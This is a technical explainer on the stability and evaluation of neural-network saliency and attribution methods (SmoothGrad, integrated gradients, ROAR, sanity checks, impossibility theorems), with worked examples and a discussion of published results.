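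With random signs, most of the terms in w · δ cancel, and the total is typically about ε no matter how many features there are. This helps explain why chosen changes were much more effective than random ones. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that maps for CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than maps for ImageNet photographs, as we would expect from the calculation.

But the simple model cannot explain why the most salient pixels change, because it multiplies every feature's score by the same factor and so preserves their ranking. The ranking can change only if different parts of the network respond to different combinations of features, as in max(x₁, x₂). The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, because the network consists of linear pieces and its gradient changes only at the kinks where they join. For these networks, Hδ is useful for describing a slightly smoothed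 version.

Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation that does cover changes in ranking. A model's gradient is at right angles to the surface formed by all inputs with the same output, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. Where this surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For example, moving 0.1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about half a degree if the radius is 10, but by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

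For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

Rescaling the gradient to a length of 1 at both inputs makes the change reflect direction alone. Distance is measured along the surface, so two inputs that are close in a straight line may be far apart if the surface folds back on itself. The contours of max(x₁, x₂) have right-angled corners where x₁ equals x₂, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees there.

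Integrated gradients is partly protected from this problem because it averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input. A change of δ in the input moves the middle of the line by only δ/2, and the points near the baseline hardly move. But the attributions can still change abruptly. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the method attributes the whole output to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (1, 1.01).

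### Changes that the model ignores

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which the model cannot be the cause of the change. They used two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values between 0 and 1, and the second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The networks have the same weights, but the second has different constants in its first layer that exactly cancel the shift, so both give identical outputs for every digit.

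Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. The same effect can occur in the loan model if the lender starts recording income as the amount above $50,000 and adds 1.2 to every score to compensate. No decision changes, but our first applicant's recorded income is now 0, so the contribution that gradient times input assigns to income falls from 1.2 to 0.

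For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. A baseline of zeros gave different maps because zero represents black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. The maps matched when the baseline was black for both. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image, again with constants to cancel it, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps even when the baseline was the darkest pixel value.

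They conclude that a reliable method should pass this test, which they call input invariance. The danger is real, but the unstated change of baseline seems more to blame than the attribution formulas. In the loan example, a recorded income of 0 meant no income before the change and $50,000 after it, so the two contributions come from comparing the applicant with different people. If the analyst adds the checkerboard to the baseline as well as to the images, integrated gradients produces the same map for both networks. Analysts can guard against this problem by defining the baseline in real terms, such as "no income", and checking it whenever the data preparation changes.

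### Is the map wrong, or is the model unstable?

When curvature is the cause, both maps may be correct. For example, max(x₁, x₂) responds only to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and only to x₂ at (1, 1.01). Ghorbani and colleagues say their own maps were correct both before and after they altered the photograph, and they attribute the fragility to the network.

This argument defends the gradient well as a measurement, but less well as an explanation. A doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy needs a reason that would still hold if the same scan had a slightly different exposure.

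Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that existing stability measures penalize attribution methods for weaknesses in the model. Max-sensitivity, for example, counts any change in the map as instability, even if the map correctly reflects a change in the output. Small changes to an image often affect the output. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused a network to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%.

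An alternative measure compares saliency maps only between nearby inputs that have similar class scores. In tests on three datasets, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each, it ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older sensitivity measure did not.

The researchers are right that a stability measure should take the output into account, but inputs with similar outputs should not always have similar maps. The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) give the same output under max(x₁, x₂), and their gradients correctly differ. The researchers also defined "similar" loosely, allowing class scores to differ by as much as 5. In the loan model, raising the score by 5 would take the first applicant's probability of approval from 0.574 to 0.995. It is also unclear whether the most stable method for one network should be the most stable for another, so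 the consistent order is only weak evidence for the new measure.

For plain gradients, the instability of the map may not be separable from the instability of the model. The gradient is an exact property of the model, so whenever it changes, the model's behaviour near the input has changed. An analyst who wants a steadier map must either average that behaviour over a wider region or change the model.

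### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues' method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) · (sum over k from 1 to n of the gradient at x + noise k)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The table shows the scores that SmoothGrad would give x₁ and x₂ for max(x₁, x₂), averaged over very many samples.

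| σ | At (1, 0.99) | At (1, 1.01) | At (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.76 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.64 and 0.36 |

With σ = 0.01, the scores still change a lot between the first two inputs. With σ = 0.1, they are nearly the same, and x₁ still gets all the credit at (1, 0.5), where it is the larger. With σ = 1, x₂ gets 0.36 at that input, even though it would have to double before it had any effect on the output. The noise must be large enough to stabilize the map without giving credit to features that do not affect the output anywhere near the input.

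For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, although the ideal amount varied between images. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They had no correct maps for comparison, so they judged the maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images. They conjecture that the method works because it averages out meaningless fluctuations in the gradient.

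The noise that SmoothGrad adds to an image can push pixels outside the valid range. A white pixel, for example, already has the highest possible value, so about half of the noisy samples push it too high. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid values add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map.

Averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the model's output over the noisy copies and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the model, and it is an open question whether that explanation is more or less faithful to the original model. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23. It also more than halved the squared error when they used the attributions to predict how larger changes to the image would affect the output. For gradients multiplied by the input,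 SmoothGrad reduced max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10.

Kiourti and colleagues report the opposite about faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests but the least faithful. They measured faithfulness by deleting random sets of pixels and correlating the change in output with the total attribution of the deleted pixels. The two findings may be compatible, because averaging shrinks large, erratic gradients, which can reduce a squared error without improving the ranking of the features.

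### Smoother activation functions

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of the input. When they compute the explanation, they replace every ReLU with a softplus function, which rounds off the kink:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

The function is almost exactly a ReLU when β is large and bends more gently as β decreases. Their upper limit on the curvature is proportional to β, so reducing β limits how far a small change in the input can turn the gradient. They found that a β of about 1 worked well. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions.

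Softplus has an effect similar to SmoothGrad's. If we write max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and replace the ReLU with softplus at β = 10, the scores at (1, 0.99) are 0.525 and 0.475, close to the SmoothGrad scores for σ = 0.1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one layer if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Both methods made maps much harder to manipulate, even when the manipulation accounted for the smoothing.

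However, a deep network with softplus functions may give different outputs from the original. Before relying on the smoothed map, an analyst should at least check that the smoothed network makes the same prediction.

### Training for stability

A developer can also train a model to have steadier gradients. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, penalise curvature during training. They define it as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient, so that a model does not appear less curved just because its outputs are on a smaller scale. For a small change δ,

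relative change in the gradient ≲ ‖δ‖ × curvature

They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Combining their method with a penalty on large gradients reduced the average curvature from 271 to 25 and made the gradients about ten times as stable under random noise. Accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training, but each pass through the training data took about 3.5 times as long. Without the penalty, each pass took only 1.6 times as long, but the curvature was 70.

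Adversarial training is an older and more common method, which trains a model on images altered to make it fail. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it made maps sparser and steadier under input noise but considerably reduced accuracy, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The size of the drop depends on how large the alterations are. Srinivas and colleagues used much smaller ones, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

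Bhusal and colleagues also report that adversarial training made maps less stable relative to the output. On CIFAR-10, their measure of this instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55. But the measure compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so the ratio can rise even if the maps change less. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training lowered the figure on all three of their datasets, though only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, it reduced accuracy by another four percentage points.

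Adversarially trained networks also tend to have saliency maps in which a person can recognise the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier whose score is w · x. The smallest change that alters its decision has a length of

|w · x| / ‖w‖

For an image of a given brightness, the distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary is largest when the gradient w has the same pattern as the image. A linear classifier that is hard to fool must therefore have gradients that resemble its inputs. Etmann and colleagues found that in deep networks this relationship holds on average but not for every image.

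When adversarial training produces a clearer saliency map, it does so by changing the model, so the new map does not show that the earlier, messier one misdescribed the original model. Retraining is useful to a developer who can deploy the new model, but an auditor has to explain the decisions of the existing one.

### Tests on transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and Srinivas and colleagues' method does not cover the attention layers of transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives some of the average max-sensitivity scores. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a transformer in which every image patch can attend to every other patch, and Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to local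 windows.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 |

Plain gradients were three and a half times as unstable on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad reduced the instability by about the same proportion on both. Grad-CAM was one of the least stable of these methods on ViT-B/16 but the most stable on Swin-B, so a result for one transformer may not hold for another. The networks also differ in size, and Nishankar and colleagues do not claim to have separated the effect of size from the effect of architecture.

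The figures are rough because the researchers used one random seed and only three altered copies of each photograph, which is too few to find the worst case. A few extreme images also dominate some averages, such as the 73 on Swin-B for a method related to SmoothGrad that measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch of the image feeds into the final layer. It was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090, but its most salient point fell inside a box around the object only 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. The calculation doesn't use the class scores, so the map would be the same whichever class the analyst wanted to explain.

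## How can a sensitivity method be tested when the right answer is unknown?

A stable sensitivity map can still be wrong. To check it directly, an analyst would already need to know which features the model relied on, which is what the map is supposed to show. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, most of which have flaws.

The simplest test is to check whether a saliency map looks plausible, such as whether it outlines the bird in a photograph that a classifier labels "bird", but this is weak evidence that the map explains the prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter has no access to the classifier and has learned nothing from data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.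 A person who knows that the photograph contains a bird may take the bird's outline for the reason behind the prediction, whatever produced the outline.

Even plain gradients can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. A pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, and so is the derivative. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map whether or not the filter is trained.

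People also tend to prefer the explanation they would have given themselves. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, which seems a sensible clue, and occlusion did not. But when the researchers removed pixels in order of their scores, starting with the highest, the output changed faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and only then faster with integrated gradients' ranking.

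### Randomizing the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests based on the minimal requirement that an explanation should change when the model changes. For one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time while the other layers kept their trained weights.

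In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a map of a medical scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The weight test used Inception v3 (a large ImageNet classifier) and small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks. The researchers compared maps using the rank correlation between pixels' scores, calculated both with signs and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

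Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and it still gave positive scores to most of the digit after the model was trained on shuffled labels.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the correlation between absolute scores before and after randomization stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gradient times input behaved the same way. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input or its difference from a baseline, so the input remains visible in the map even if the gradients are noise.

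Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their response, *A Note about* (2018), pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score exactly zero for any network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

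When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation between absolute scores dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the images. Their calculation shows that integrated gradients does not ignore the model, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map that shows only absolute values.

The problem may also be smaller for text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. The new integrated gradients scores were almost unrelated to the old ones. Each word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and the researchers think positive and negative terms cancel, leaving little trace of the input.

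### Does a failed test mean a bad method?

Maps for a trained and a random network can be similar because both maps are correct. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network responds mostly to its strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed for this reason. ImageNet photographs cause a similar problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

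They designed new tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. For one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph whose class belonged to a particular group of five, which included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients gave the same result.

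In another task, the researchers added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model, but they don't show that it is informative about an ordinary photograph of one object. A map of that object would look right even if the model had relied on something else. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, although in their tasks they knew what the map should highlight.

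Passing the tests is not strong evidence either, because pure noise passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two patches A and B:

(2 · covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the fraction is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients.

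Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so the grass should score zero before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. They prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the class scores can stay much the same after one layer is randomized.

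Binder and colleagues used a different test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had helped invent, also did well. They conclude that a randomization test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

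Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomizes the whole network and does not compare the maps directly:

score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the original map) / entropy of the original map

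Entropy measures how evenly the attributions spread over a range of values. The researchers expect it to rise when the network is randomized, because the map should then contain less information. A fixed edge detector would score zero because its output doesn't depend on the network.

The entropy version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. None of the ten methods ranked first on every network and dataset, and all ten changed enough to pass a simple yes-or-no test. In some cases Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the data and the methods compared. The entropy version improved on this, scoring between 0.55 and 0.74, but that is hardly enough to settle which attribution method is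 best.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests check the ranking against the model being explained, and neither requires a correct ranking for comparison.

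The two tests can disagree about which ranking is better. Consider the following function at (1, 1, 1), with 0 standing for a missing feature:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 · x₃

Integrated gradients gives the three features 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and occlusion gives them 0, 0 and 0.1. The table shows the output after each step, with ties broken in favour of x₁.

| Test and ranking | Start | After 1 feature | After 2 | After 3 |
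|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, integrated gradients | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Deletion, occlusion | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Insertion, integrated gradients | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Insertion, occlusion | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

After one step, occlusion scores better on deletion and integrated gradients scores better on insertion. After two steps, the results are reversed. A poor score at one point on the curve may therefore mean only that the method and the test measure different things. A good score can also be circular, because a method that searches for the mask that most reduces the output should do well on a test of how much a mask reduces the output.

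Partly deleted images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information needed to classify the images was still there but the original network could not use it.

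### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues included retraining in their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They calculated a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured the networks' accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should drop further than it does after random pixels are removed.

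"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much the maps vary.

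These results are less damning than they seem, because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. Suppose a lender's records include credit history, which predicts default well, but the lender's model ignores it. A ranking that put credit history first would do well on ROAR even though credit history has no effect on the model's decisions.

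Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an artificial example that shows the same problem. Their data had 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and deleted them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began to delete the informative features. They take this as evidence that ROAR is more reliable. But all 16 features also contained a shared disturbance unrelated to the label. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that disturbance and subtract it, so it does depend on them. Deletion without retraining was therefore the correct test of what the original model relied on.

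A method can also get a low ROAR score because features are redundant and the new network learns to use those that remain. If the removed pixels are exactly those of a bird, the new network may recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

ROAR's results also depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed parts of bird photographs without using a model to choose them, then trained new networks on the altered photographs. The table gives these networks' accuracy.

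| Share of the image removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region. This puts maps made of scattered dots at a disadvantage, which probably explains part of the poor result for plain gradients.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect with its own method, which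 scored slightly below Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed its maps. A higher ROAR score is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the competing maps are about equally smooth.

### Comparing the size of the scores

Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only the ranking of the features. Sensitivity-n also uses the scores themselves, any n of which should add up to the effect of removing those n features together. If features interact, no list of scores can meet this requirement for every n. For example, removing either feature from min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) changes nothing, so both scores must be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the same two scores must add up to 1.

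Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they studied meet the requirement for every n only if the model behaves linearly, so they measure how close each method comes. For each n, they remove 100 random sets of n features and calculate the correlation between the sets' total scores and the changes in output. Occlusion did best for small sets and got worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for large ones. All the methods did almost perfectly on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network was close to linear.

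A low correlation may reflect interactions in the model that no list of scores could capture, or the strange inputs that deletion creates. A high correlation doesn't show that the scores have the right scale, because doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Infidelity, a measure proposed by Yeh and colleagues, does penalise the wrong scale. It uses the attributions Φ to predict how the output will change when the analyst subtracts a perturbation δ from the input, and averages the squared error:

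infidelity = mean over δ of (sum over features of δᵢΦᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − δ)))²

The choice of perturbations can determine which method has the lower infidelity. In the earlier example, min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the gradient is 0 for both features and integrated gradients gives each 0.5. If the analyst removes x₁, x₂ or both with equal probability, the infidelity is 1/3 for the gradient and 1/6 for integrated gradients. If the analyst instead subtracts 0.1 from the same features, the output never changes, so the infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 0.005 for integrated gradients. A low infidelity shows that the scores predict the response to the chosen perturbations, which is useful if the analyst cares about those perturbations.

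Infidelity is also hard to compare between models, because the squared error depends on the scale of the outputs and how smoothly they vary. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients had an average infidelity of 2.84 over ten images on the trained Inception network. Randomizing the final layer lowered it to 0.06 without making the network easier to understand, and randomizing the next block as well raised it to 1,234.

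### Planting the answer

A developer can also train a model on data in which only one known feature predicts the label, and check whether the map highlights that feature. The espresso and baboon pairs work this way. Or the developer can plant a backdoor by training the model to associate a small mark with a particular class. If adding the mark changes the prediction, the map should highlight the mark.

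Planted features come closest to providing a right answer, but the developer has to confirm that the model uses them. A classifier that is right 77% of the time, like the one trained on pairs, may be relying on the wrong photograph when it makes a mistake, and an accurate map would then highlight that photograph. The model might also use an accidental clue, such as a visible seam around a pasted object. If the model is highly accurate on new data and its prediction changes when the developer removes the feature, a low score is more likely to be caused by the method.

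Knowing which features a model uses does not determine how much credit each should get, as the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed. A planted test is also usually easier than the real task, so a method that finds a bright square in the corner may miss a subtle change in the texture of a lung.

### When methods disagree

An analyst who doesn't know the right answer can compare several methods, but they may disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

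Disagreement between methods can be harmless if they measure different things. The first loan applicant's sensitivities and contributions rank debt and income in opposite orders, with postcode last in both. The rank correlation between the two lists, ignoring signs, is 0.5, although both are correct. Disagreement is more worrying between methods that claim to measure the same thing, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart from a single median.

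Recent benchmarks have not identified a clearly best method. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) tests whether the parts of an image that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation map. Tan hides random regions thousands of times, ranks the regions by their effect on the prediction and on the map, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. On handwritten digits, most methods scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT fell to 0.35 and Grad-CAM to 0.05, while layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.61 to about zero.

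The drop suggests that success on digits is a poor predictor of success on other images, but the test may cause part of the drop because, as Tan acknowledges, hiding regions creates unusual images. The premise is also doubtful for plain gradients. Hiding a feature changes the loan model's score but never its gradient, so the test would penalize a method that describes the model's sensitivity perfectly.

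Tan also asked 21 people to rate maps of ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well with the raters and on the new test, which Tan takes as some support for the test. But the raters might also have rated an edge detector's output highly.

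## What do attribution scores allow one to conclude about a model?

People usually read an attribution as a prediction about what the model would do if the feature changed. A correctly calculated score may not support that reading. Take two invented models, each with a single feature x:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the outputs of f and g both go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9, so the score can't be used to tell whether raising x will raise or lower a model's output.

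The score correctly describes how the output at the input differs from the output at the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to infer how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no way of reading scores from any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, is guaranteed to beat random guessing about that behaviour.

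### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats the analyst's question as a hypothesis test. The question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether raising x by 0.1 raises the output. The analyst sees the attributions Φ(f) but not the model, and follows a rule h that converts the attributions into a probability of answering "yes". Two numbers describe how well the rule does on the hardest models:

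true-positive rate = lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models for which the answer is yes

true-negative rate = lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models for which the answer is no

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. An analyst who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability q scores q and 1 − q, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

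true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

It assumes that the question concerns only a limited region around the input, with at least part of the baseline outside it, and that the class of possible models includes functions that can vary freely outside that region. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

The proof uses two models that have the same attributions but different answers. The function g can be adapted to provide one such model for any score a. Its slope stays at −1 between 0.5 and 1, so raising x slightly at the input lowers the output whatever the score. If the slope between 0 and 0.5 is 2a + 1, the attribution is a. A slope of 3 gives the score of 1 above, a slope of 21 gives a score of 10, and a slope of −7 gives a score of −4. A straight line with a suitable slope, or another bent function, can produce the same scores while rising at the input.

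With several features, one can add up functions of this kind, one per feature. Because attribution is linear and unused features get zero, each feature's score depends only on its own function, so the scores can be set one at a time.

Given two such models, the rule receives identical attributions, so it answers "yes" with the same probability q for both. Its true-positive rate is therefore at most q and its true-negative rate is at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1. More computing power or a cleverer rule would not help, because the attributions are the same for both models.

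### Giving advice and finding irrelevant features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means telling a person how to change a decision. The functions f and g show why a positive score for a rejected applicant's income does not imply that more income would help.

The other use is checking whether a model relies on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, but a score can mislead in both directions. If a = 0 in the construction above, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so the feature scores zero even though changing it changes the output. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives x a score of 1 at x = 2, even though small changes to x there don't change the output. A developer would have to decide whether "relies on" means that slightly altering the watermark changes the prediction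 or that deleting it does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients often performed close to random guessing. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs could outperform more complex attribution methods. These experiments matter because the proof relies on models chosen to make attribution methods fail, and ordinary training does not select models for that purpose.

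### Linear models and very small changes

The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. Dividing a contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline then gives the weight, which holds everywhere. The first loan applicant's debt contributed −1.0 over a distance of 0.5, so each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 2.0. (If the feature equals its baseline value, both numbers are zero and the contribution reveals nothing about the weight.)

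Even then, the conclusion is only about the model. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, a linear model could use features that carry no information about the label to cancel out a disturbance in the other features. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give such variables non-zero scores. A scientist who took a suppressor variable for a marker of disease would be wrong, but the score would correctly show that the model uses it.

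The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, because they do not satisfy completeness. By definition, the gradient is right for an infinitesimal change. At x = 1, it is 1 for f and −1 for g. But real changes in income are finite, and the gradient alone does not show how large a change it can accurately predict.

### How much does a worst case matter?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what a recipient would need to know for an explanation to be useful. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

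For the class of all differentiable functions, a gradient rules out nothing, because one can alter any such function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to give it the required gradient without changing its predictions on the sample. This holds even if there is a limit on how steep the functions can be, but gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. For the unrestricted classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative.

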